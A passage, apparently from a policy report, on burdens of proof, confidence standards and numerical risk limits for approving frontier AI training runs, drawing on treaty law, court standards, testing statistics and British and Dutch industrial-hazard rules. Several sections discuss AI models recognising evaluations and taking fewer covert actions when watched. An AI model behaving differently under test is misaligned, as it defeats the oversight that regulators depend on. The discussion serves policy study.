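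The leading judgment on treaties that endorse precaution but don't mention the burden of proof is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills beside a river that the two countries share and manage under a 1975 treaty. It argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, or at least placed it equally on both states. The Court disagreed. It said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty, but this did not mean that the approach reversed the burden. The state that asserts a fact has to establish it, although the Court expected the other state to co-operate by providing any relevant evidence it held. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to consult and co-operate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment.

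If members want precaution to reverse the burden of proof, they should write that into the agreement and specify where the reversal applies. *Pulp Mills* was a dispute between states over mills that one of them had already authorised, not an application for permission. A developer might have to persuade a reviewer that its run was safe, while a neighbouring state that later challenged the approval might still have to prove that the run was dangerous.

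The two states' records suggest that a delegation's view of the burden of proof is not fixed. Uruguay voted for the World Charter in 1982 and Argentina abstained, but by 2010 Argentina wanted the burden reversed and Uruguay did not. Changes of government over those 28 years may explain some of this, but each state also took the position in court that would help it win.

### Proposals to make AI developers prove safety

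Wasil and colleagues use "affirmative safety" to mean a rule requiring developers to show regulators that their activities keep risks below set limits. Regulators would choose the types of harm and the limit for each. Developers would supply evidence about the model's behaviour, inner workings and training, and about the company itself, such as its security and its ability to respond to an emergency. The paper gives 1 in 100,000 as an example of a limit for AI-enabled biological weapons but no time period, which a drafter would have to add.

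The usual form for presenting this evidence is a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how AI developers might write one, takes the method from six British industries. A safety case does not by itself determine who bears the burden of persuasion, because a regulator might still have to prove it wrong before refusing approval. Most AI proposals also place that burden on the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have states decide how much risk to tolerate and developers show that they stay within that limit. It suggests that this could encourage companies to release models in phases, giving regulators more chance to oversee them.

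*Taking control* proposes a stricter arrangement under a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Only MAGIC could train models above a cap of 10²⁴ computing operations. Companies working below the cap but above a lower "danger" threshold would have to provide affirmative evidence of safety to MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. Smaller projects would be unaffected.

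The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so companies could not apply to train frontier models. The burden of proof for those models would fall on MAGIC, which could proceed once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe. But this makes the consortium both the applicant and one of its judges. Its researchers would face less commercial pressure than a company's, but they might still want to build the model because they had joined to do so. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* addresses a similar problem by separating roles within a project. Technical teams would have to present a safety case to a board before passing each of a series of thresholds.

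Other proposals stop short of licensing. A law can require developers to notify a regulator without having to persuade it, as TSCA did for new chemicals. Belfield treats notification as a first step towards approval, while Anthropic's bill relies on court action instead of a licence. Notification is a small burden for a careful developer, and governments would at least know which training runs are planned. Whether it protects anyone depends on what the regulator can do before the notice period ends, and the experience with chemicals is discouraging.

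### Objections to a burden on developers

The most familiar objection is that no amount of testing can establish that a model has no dangerous abilities, so critics think the requirement amounts to a ban. Supporters reply that the developer only has to show that the risk is below a limit, and can do so with testable claims. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a suggestion that early safety cases could use tests to show that a model lacks a particular capability, and later ones could use mathematical models and formal proofs. The UK's AI Security Institute has helped to publish an outline of an argument that a model lacks the capability for cyberattacks.

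This reply works better for releasing a model than for training it. A developer cannot show that a model fails at cyberattacks before the model exists, but it can ask for permission in stages. Suppose an applicant plans to use eight times the computing power of its last run and agrees to stop after each doubling. It would first have to persuade reviewers only about the first doubling, and they could test the result before considering the second. Each forecast would cover a twofold increase instead of an eightfold one. The pauses would cost money, and a dangerous ability could still appear within a single step, but the applicant might be able to meet this burden of proof.

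Another objection is that the burden helps large companies. If preparing the evidence costs $20 million (an invented figure), it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Stephenson acknowledged a similar drawback for chemicals, where the cost of tests might discourage companies from innovating, and suggested tying the requirements to production volume, as Canada and the EU do. A threshold of computing power would serve the same purpose for AI. Governments could also pay for shared tests.

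Putting the burden on the regulator can favour established companies too. When the EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market, and their makers did not have to submit them for review. If a treaty applied only to new training runs, companies that already had powerful models could keep selling them while newcomers applied for permission.

Cautious developers might also fall behind reckless ones. Supporters of a common rule reply that a strict voluntary policy puts the company that adopts it at a disadvantage, while a legal burden applies to its competitors as well. *Taking control* points out that the early company policies allowed a company to abandon its own limits if it believed that a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. A treaty could remove that excuse among its members, but not for a developer in a state that stayed outside. A rival's progress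 would not help an applicant prove that its own run was safe, so members who want reviewers to take rivals into account would need a separate provision.

A less common worry is that whoever has to produce the evidence will look hardest for results that help their case. Developers who design their own tests may submit long files that leave out the difficult questions. The treaty could reduce this problem by specifying the tests in advance and having independent evaluators run them at the developer's expense. The developer would still bear the burden of production but would not control the evidence.

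### The options for a drafter

States should find it easier to agree on who must produce evidence than on who bears the burden of persuasion. A cost-benefit reviewer needs information as much as a precautionary one does, and the developer usually has it. Security-driven states may object to showing it to foreigners, but that objection is about secrecy, not about who must produce the evidence. The most promising compromise on persuasion is probably to shift that burden to the developer when a required test gives a worrying result, because each side then gets its preferred rule for some applications.

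| Rule | If the evidence settles nothing | Case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant produces the evidence and must persuade | Refusal | A safe run that nobody yet knows how to prove safe |
| The regulator must find the evidence and persuade | Approval | A dangerous run whose developer avoided the revealing test |
| The applicant produces the evidence; the regulator must persuade | Approval, if the file is complete | A model that behaves well only because it recognises tests |
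| The burden shifts to the applicant after a worrying test result | Depends on the result | A danger that the chosen test does not measure |
| Only listed kinds of run are eligible for a permit | Refusal | A harmless new method that is not on the list |
| The developer notifies and waits | The run goes ahead | A danger that takes longer to assess than the notice period |
| The treaty is silent | Whoever asserts a fact must establish it, if a tribunal follows *Pulp Mills* | A dispute in which each side says that the other made the assertion |

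Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. The developer of such a system could report every test result honestly, and reviewers could find nothing wrong, yet those results would reveal little about how the system behaves elsewhere. Under a divided burden, reviewers who suspected this would have to approve the next run unless they could prove it. A drafter who chooses a divided burden could require the applicant to show that the tests are reliable, and leave the regulator to prove only what the results mean.

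## Deciding how confident the decision-maker must be

A claim such as "the chance that this run causes a catastrophe is below one in 10,000" is incomplete until reviewers say how sure they are of it. This is why members X and Y in the opening example could share that limit and still vote differently. If a treaty states only the limit, each reviewer will privately choose a confidence level.

Together, the two numbers give the chance that the risk exceeds the limit, but not how far it might exceed it. Two applicants might both reach 90% confidence, yet if the reviewers are wrong, one run could be twice as risky as the treaty allows and the other a thousand times as risky. A drafter could address this by adding a looser limit that must be met with higher confidence. For instance, the treaty could require 90% confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 and 99% confidence that it is below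 one in 1,000.

### What each mistake costs

A reviewer can calculate a threshold for approval from how bad wrongful approval and wrongful refusal would be. Suppose a run brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, and refusing it brings neither. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, approving the run is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average. This is positive when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), so a reviewer who wants the best average outcome should approve the run below that threshold and refuse it above.

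Now suppose that three members accept the same estimate, a 1-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe, but disagree about how large the loss would be.

| Loss compared with benefit (invented) | Approve if the probability is below | Verdict at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 11 | approve |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,001 | approve |
| 100,000 times | 1 in 100,001 | refuse |

All three members read the evidence alike, so they would do better to argue about the size of the loss. But the member that refuses will probably say that the evidence is too weak and ask for tests that lower the estimate fiftyfold, and the other two will think it is being unreasonable about the evidence.

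The same reasoning determines how confident reviewers must be that a run is within a risk limit. If wrongly accepting that claim is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, they should accept it only when they are at least 19/20, or 95%, sure. Y's demand for 95% confidence therefore implies that ratio, while X's demand for 75% implies a ratio of only 3 to 1. In criminal law, the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone preferred acquitting ten guilty people to convicting one innocent person, and *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* notes that theorists have derived a threshold of about 90% from his ratio.

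The rule is a poor guide when *L* has no upper bound. Some people think human extinction would be worse than any finite loss, in which case the threshold is zero and no evidence could justify approval. If refusing a run carried some chance of extinction, the same reasoning would forbid refusal too. To use the rule, members have to put a finite value on the worst outcome. Otherwise, they have to set a risk limit directly instead of deriving it from losses.

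The rule also treats the decision as final, but reviewers who refuse a run can approve it next year, while they cannot undo a catastrophe. Suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 5% and that reviewers would then know for certain whether the run was dangerous. Approving immediately is better than waiting only if *p* is below 0.05*B*/(0.05*B* + *L*). With a loss 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. A year's research would rarely provide such certainty, and the case for delay is weaker the less reviewers could learn.

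The answer also depends on whose losses reviewers count. Suppose a catastrophe would cause worldwide losses 1,000 times as large as the benefit, with a fifth of those losses falling on members. Reviewers who counted only members' losses would approve runs with a risk of up to one in 201, about five times the threshold they would use if they counted everyone's. People in non-member states would bear most of the danger without a vote. A drafter can correct this by instructing reviewers to count harm wherever it occurs. Separate disputes concern what belongs in *B* and whether refusing a run leaves things as they were.

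### Phrases that judges read as different numbers

A treaty could express the required confidence in words. Clermont, in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, observes that there could have been a continuum of standards, but in practice there are three: the balance of probabilities (which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 American judges translated these phrases into percentages.

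| Phrase | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

The judges were a convenience sample, nearly all from state trial courts, but their averages for reasonable doubt closely match those from surveys decades earlier. Individual judges differ much more than the averages do. In a survey published in 1971, about a third of judges equated reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, a third with 90% or 95%, and a third with 80%. When a federal judge in New York asked the ten judges of his court, their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. Under the error-cost rule, an answer of 76% implies that a wrongful conviction is about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and an answer of 95% implies that it is 19 times as bad. Those ten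 judges worked in the same court under the same law, so reviewers from a dozen countries, some reading the treaty in translation, would probably differ at least as much.

Even the strictest phrase may be too weak for some purposes. Suppose a treaty required proof beyond reasonable doubt that a run would not cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who read that as 90% certainty could approve a run with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But if the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, approval is justified only when the chance is below about one in 1,000. The phrases make more sense when they describe confidence that the risk is below a numerical limit, as in "clear and convincing evidence that the risk is below one in 10,000".

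Numbers seem to guide decisions better than words. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a research review, reports that jurors found for plaintiffs less often as the standard rose when the instructions expressed it as a probability, but not when they defined it only in words. Giving the words official definitions may not be enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public in a survey described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* took it to mean between 65% and 75%. The survey's researchers found that people understood best when they saw the words and the number together.

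Many lawyers still dislike numerical standards. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reports the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's worry that jurors who are told an acceptable risk of error will accept less proof than they should. Tribe was concerned that a court might convict a defendant knowing it had a stated chance of being wrong. An AI reviewer already works with stated chances of harm, so the objection has less force there. A better reason for caution is that a precise threshold can make a rough estimate look precise. The physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for this after the Challenger disaster, when he found that officials had turned engineers' judgments into risk figures that were far too low.

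### What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice requires more certainty for graver accusations. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on 19 November, it found that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. The lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence because of the seriousness of the allegation. He considers this standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Amanda Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, contrasts it with the more flexible requirements that the Court applies elsewhere.

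Copying this approach could produce the opposite of what a precautionary state wants. In The Hague, the accuser bears the burden of proof and a graver accusation needs stronger evidence, which protects states from a wrongful finding of genocide. If an objecting state had to prove that a training run was dangerous, the same principle would require the strongest evidence before anyone could act on the worst dangers. Under the error-cost rule, a larger possible loss instead justifies refusal at a lower probability.

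The judgment also shows that judges can agree on the wording of a standard and still apply it differently. The Court split nine to six on whether Myanmar had committed genocide. Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) describes how the judges accepted that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. The dissenters thought the majority had diluted the threshold, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Milanovic thinks that description has some validity, though he regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole.

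So the Court could be "fully convinced" even when six of its fifteen judges were not. An AI treaty would have to specify whose confidence counts. Suppose the standard is 95% and three reviewers are 97%, 96% and 70% confident. A majority vote would approve the run, but the average confidence is only 88%, and a unanimity rule would let the third reviewer block it.

Two of the Court's methods could be useful to an AI body. Akin explains that where Myanmar controlled the relevant information or kept investigators out, the Court drew inferences against it more freely, without formally lowering the standard. Reviewers could do likewise with an applicant who withheld test results. The Court also considered the standard that earlier investigators had used. It was somewhat cautious about a UN mission that had looked only for "reasonable grounds to believe", though it found the mission's methods rigorous,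 and it gave considerable weight to a body that had collected evidence to the criminal standard. An AI reviewer who relied on a national institute's finding would similarly need to know how sure the institute had to be before making it.

### What testing can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total required rises to about 47,000.

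Those 30,000 clean trials also support the claim that the rate is below one in 43,000 with 50% confidence, or below one in 6,500 with 99% confidence. An applicant could truthfully quote any of these figures, which is a practical reason for a treaty to specify the confidence level. The bound also means that states that disagree about losses will disagree about how much testing to require. To get the upper bound below the error-cost threshold, reviewers need about 33 clean trials if the loss is 10 times the benefit, about 3,000 if it is 1,000 times, and about 300,000 if it is 100,000 times.

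In the invented application at the start, outside testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that defeated every safeguard. Even if each hour counted as an independent trial, the bound would be one success per 1,000 hours. If attackers then spent a million hours on the released model, the test result would be compatible with as many as a thousand successes.

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their immediate reason for writing was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By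 the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the software. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Modelling the software's internal structure does not avoid the difficulty, because checking the model's assumptions also requires an impractical amount of testing.

Experience in use can add to the evidence, but in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation. The arithmetic behind that judgement has not changed. An AI body could hardly gather the missing hours of operation by running a model that might cause a catastrophe.

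### Why clean AI tests may count for less

Running 30,000 automated trials of a frontier model may be quite affordable, but making them independent and similar to real use is harder. If testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one a hundred times, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 trials, which would put the bound at one in 100. Attackers also search for the rare request that works rather than choosing requests at random, and they can then repeat and share it.

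A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test item as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated and more when they were unaware.

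In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of the tests, 30,000 clean trials contain 3,000 informative ones, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour outside tests. A drafter could require applicants to estimate how often the model recognises tests and to discount the number of trials accordingly. But that estimate would be uncertain, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

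A treaty that set its limit on the probability of catastrophe far below one in 10,000 would therefore have to accept other evidence, such as an argument that barriers would hold even if the model misbehaved. Reviewers would then need to allow for the chance that this argument is wrong.

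## How countries set numerical risk limits for industrial hazards

British policy would normally tolerate a yearly risk of death of at most one in 10,000 for a member of the public near a hazardous plant, which matches the invented limit in these examples. The Dutch limit for a home near such a plant is one in a million. Both countries are rich and run similar chemical works, so states can differ a hundredfold over acceptable risk even when the technology is familiar.

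Regulators measure the risk from industrial hazards in two ways. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of death from the hazard. Societal risk is how often an accident kills *N* or more people. Regulators usually plot it as a curve of yearly frequency against *N*.

A limit on individual risk does not control societal risk. Suppose two plants each expose 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. The first kills one neighbour at a time, about once in 1,000 years. The second kills all 1,000 together, once in a million years. Both plants have the same individual risk and the same average number of deaths per year, but a government may well regard the second as worse.

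### The British and Dutch limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, first published its criteria for tolerable risk in 1988, for nuclear power stations. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the approach to other industries and divides risks into three bands.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts industrial risks into three bands. The top band starts at a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. HSE would rule out an activity in this band whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE regards a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable and usually asks for little more. A risk between these levels is "tolerable" if the operator reduces it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must adopt a precaution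 unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

ALARP also places the burden of proof on the operator, though the argument is about cost as well as safety. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (Control of Major Accident Hazards), which HSE has since withdrawn, explained the test to inspectors of major chemical sites. If a measure looked reasonable on engineering grounds, operators had to adopt it unless they could show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

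The three bands combine approaches that regulatory traditions keep separate. The upper limit protects each person regardless of the benefits to others, as a precautionary reviewer would want. In the middle band, regulators compare costs with benefits but give extra weight to safety. A treaty could use this structure even if its members disagreed about where to set the boundaries.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published one numerical limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the risk at the Canvey Island installations on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that a criterion derived from chemical sites may not suit dam failures or stadium crushes.

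Dutch law makes the individual limit binding. It prohibits homes and large offices where the yearly risk of death exceeds one in a million. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local authorities, the calculation assumes that someone stays at that spot day and night, outdoors and unprotected. The limit does not cover people on the plant's own site.

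For societal risk, the Netherlands long used a guide value that authorities could depart from if they gave reasons. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, give it as 0.001/*N*² a year, where *N* is the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. HSE's inspectors extended the Canvey Island point along a less steep line, 0.01/*N*, which requires such an accident to be only ten times rarer.

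| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guide value, per year | British upper limit, per year | British figure divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The two lines differ by a factor of 10*N*, so the disagreement grows with the size of the accident. The disagreement is over whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. The Dutch guide treats societal risk as a measure of disruption to society, which gives some reason to count the single accident as worse. HSE noted in its guidance that research had questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the calculation, and it preferred to compare the average number of deaths. For an accident that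 kills a million people, the British line would allow one in 100 million years and the Dutch line one in a thousand trillion years, though neither government drew its line with an AI catastrophe in mind.

The Netherlands has since changed how it handles societal risk. Its Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, keeps the one-in-a-million limit for individuals but replaces the test against the guide value with "attention areas", zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The local authority decides what protection people in the zone need, and new buildings there may have to meet stricter construction rules. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation had found that the old curves meant little to local politicians and residents.

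Probability still affects how the zones are drawn. The 2020 guide excluded accidents expected less than once in a billion years, and officials were discussing a cutoff of once in 100 million years instead. The concept of societal risk also remains, defined in the municipal gazette, Gemeenteblad (2026), as the yearly chance that at least ten people die.

### One plant under both systems

Suppose a plant could have an accident that kills 100 people, and engineers expect it once in 100,000 years. That frequency is 100 times the old Dutch guide value of one in 10 million a year. In Britain, the upper limit for 100 deaths is one in 10,000 a year, and HSE's guidance put the lower boundary at one in a million. The plant falls in the band between them, where the operator weighs further precautions against their cost.

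The British calculation can justify leaving the plant as it is. An accident that kills 100 people once in 100,000 years causes an average of 0.001 deaths a year, or 0.03 over 30 years. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so eliminating this accident would be worth about £50,000. The guidance also mentioned a suggestion that costs should be at most ten times the benefits, which would be about £500,000 here. A £2 million precaution that removed the danger entirely would therefore fail the test, unless it was already good practice in the industry or brought other benefits, such as avoiding clean-up costs. HSE's policy at the time was also not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk.

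But the plant could still have been legal in the Netherlands. Omgevingsweb's *Inhoudelijke veranderingen externe veiligheid* (2020), a comparison of the old and new Dutch rules, confirms that under the old rules an authority could exceed the guide value if it justified the decision. In Britain, the operator has to provide the justification, by explaining why it won't spend more to reduce the risk.

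The binding Dutch limit on individual risk might not stop the plant either. If the accident would kill everyone in one neighbourhood, each resident's risk is one in 100,000, ten times the limit, so the limit would not allow their homes there. But if the danger is a toxic cloud that the wind is equally likely to carry to any one of 20 neighbourhoods of 100 people, each resident's risk falls to one in two million. Every home then meets the limit, although the accident kills 100 people just as often.

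A hundredfold gap between two countries' written limits can also exaggerate the difference in how safe their plants are. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about one in 21,000 in construction and one in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, against a limit of one in 1,000. HSE also expects operators to follow good practice whatever their estimated risk.

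Britain also comes closer to the Dutch limit for new housing near an existing plant. HSE advises planners against most significant developments where the yearly risk exceeds ten in a million, looks more closely at those between one and ten in a million, and has no safety objection below that. It is stricter here because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than rebuilding a plant. The harm measured can also differ, since the planning calculations use the risk of a "dangerous dose" while the general limits use the risk of death. A negotiator comparing national limits would need to check that they concern the same decision and the same harm.

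### Common duties without a common limit

These national limits coexist with shared European law. The Seveso directives, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and those running larger sites must also submit a safety report. Planning authorities must consider accident hazards when they decide what may be built nearby, and must consult the public. But the directives do not set a maximum probability of death.

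Each country has interpreted these duties differently. Taken literally, "all measures necessary" sounds stricter than the British ALARP test because it does not mention cost, but HSE treated the two as equivalent when Britain applied the directive. British regulations have kept the duty since Britain left the EU. The Netherlands applies the same directive alongside its one-in-a-million limit.

In 2002, Lauridsen and colleagues described a different approach in France, where planners set distances by calculating the consequences of selected accidents. For ammonia, the inner boundary was where the concentration would kill 1% of the people exposed for half an hour. The likelihood of an accident did not affect that distance, so making a tank ten times less likely to burst would not have shrunk the zone around it.

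An AI treaty could similarly require every developer to submit a safety case and every state to consider it, without setting a common risk limit. This would be easier to negotiate, and reviewers in different countries would at least receive the same kinds of document. But states could all comply with the treaty and still make opposite decisions about the same training run.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

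Even if the members agreed on a limit, they would still need to calculate the same risk from the same facts. ASSURANCE, an EU project that ran from 1998 to 2001, tested whether specialists could do this. Seven teams from six European countries, including consultants, research institutes, a university and HSE's own specialists, analysed the same real ammonia store. All received the same documents, visited the site once and could question its staff.

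The ammonia store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for lorries. The teams first identified possible accidents, then estimated how often each would happen and how far the ammonia would spread. They also analysed a common set of 11 accidents so that the project's organisers could compare their answers. Six teams calculated probabilities, while the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail for an accident to happen.

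Lauridsen and colleagues found that estimates of the same accident's frequency differed by up to four orders of magnitude. One team expected a certain 10-inch pipe to break once in 2,500 years, and another once in 50 million years. Some of the difference was an artifact of the exercise, because the teams assumed different pipe lengths and hours of use, which the plant's staff could have settled. With the same assumptions, the highest estimate for that pipe was only six times the lowest.

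Other disagreements remained. For a break where a lorry connects to the store, estimates still ranged from about once in 500 years to once in seven million years. The team with the highest estimated frequency had included causes such as the lorry moving by accident or someone connecting it badly. No general failure data existed for these causes, so the team guessed. The other five estimates were within a factor of about 40 of one another. The lack of data does not make these causes less frequent, so it is not a good reason to discard the highest estimate.

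The teams interpreted the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed the tank vanished and released all its contents at once. Others assumed the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed damage to 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

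The differences would have changed decisions about nearby land. Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk, and the organisers converted each risk zone into a circle of equal area. The table applies a one-in-a-million limit to an imaginary home 1,200 metres from the plant.

| Team | Radius of the 1-in-100,000 zone | Radius of the 1-in-a-million zone | Home at 1,200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
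| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m | forbid |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m | allow |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m | forbid |
| 4 | 545 m | 820 m | allow |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m | allow |

Under the same limit, two of the five teams would forbid the home and three would allow it. The choice of team can matter more than a tenfold difference in the limit. Team 3 would keep homes 1,310 metres away under a limit of one in 100,000, while Team 4 would keep them only 820 metres away under a limit ten times as strict. A state that negotiated the limit it wanted could therefore lose everything it had gained through its partners' choice of analysts.

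Ignoring probability, as the French planners did, would not have solved the problem, because the teams' estimates of the consequences differed widely. For a burst pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which 1% of people would die ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres.

The six teams that calculated probabilities did agree that the societal risk was well above the Dutch guide value, although the organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences between the teams. When a plant is far over the limit, even crude estimates are enough to show it. The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. Reviewers may therefore find it easier to agree on which of two designs is safer than on whether either meets a limit.

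In an earlier exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues mention, each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Reviewers of a training run who rely on one analysis and its margin of error may therefore believe they have reached 95% confidence when a second team would have put the risk far outside that margin.

The Dutch authorities prescribe the method along with the limit, so two consultants should reach much the same answer for the same plant. Their rules specify the software, the failures to include, and how to model the surrounding population. Omgevingsweb reports that under the new Act applicants must also submit their calculation files, so officials can rerun the calculations.

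If the prescribed software underestimates a risk tenfold, every applicant who uses it will too. A common method therefore does more to treat applicants equally than to protect people living near the site. A treaty that adopted one would need a procedure for correcting it when new evidence appeared.

### What accident records can support

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have more operating experience to check their numbers against. For large airliners, American and European authorities expect each failure that would be catastrophic to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. They derived this limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. The authorities therefore set a target of one in ten million per flight-hour for all such faults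 together, and divided it equally among the 100 or so possible catastrophic failures they assumed an aircraft had.

Accident records are therefore a much better test of the total than of each share. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, to take a round number, a rate of one accident per ten million hours means five a year, and investigators would soon notice if there were 20. But a single aircraft type that flies 5 million hours a year would need 600 years to accumulate the three billion failure-free hours that a one-in-a-billion claim requires, so manufacturers have to rely on engineering analysis for that figure.

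The one-in-a-billion limit is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to a single type of failure per flight hour. Someone who flies 100 hours a year at the overall target of one in ten million an hour has a yearly risk of death from system faults of about one in 100,000, if nobody survives such accidents. That is ten times the Dutch limit for a home near a chemical plant. A treaty would have to state whether its limit applies to each danger, each training run or each year.

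Nuclear regulators set targets for the probability of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged, whether or not radiation escapes. A common benchmark for existing reactors is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have proposed one in 100,000 for new ones. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about two such accidents would be expected at the first rate.

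The best-known nuclear meltdown accidents happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the true rate matched the benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 32%, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the total to five reactors. The chance of five or more would be only about 5% if the meltdowns were independent, but a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Whether the world's reactors appear to have met the benchmark therefore depends partly on whether one counts accidents or reactors. Both counts also combine very different designs, so neither is a good guide to the risk from a particular reactor.

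The operating record is too short to show that new reactors meet the target of less than one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 750 years with 400 reactors running. Regulators who apply the target rely instead on models of how pumps, valves and operators fail, and the ASSURANCE teams disagreed most about failure frequencies of that kind.

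## Agreeing on a probability of AI catastrophe that cannot be measured

The teams that analysed the ammonia store could settle part of their disagreement by asking the staff how long a pipe was. People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe have no such facts to look up, because no AI catastrophe has ever happened.

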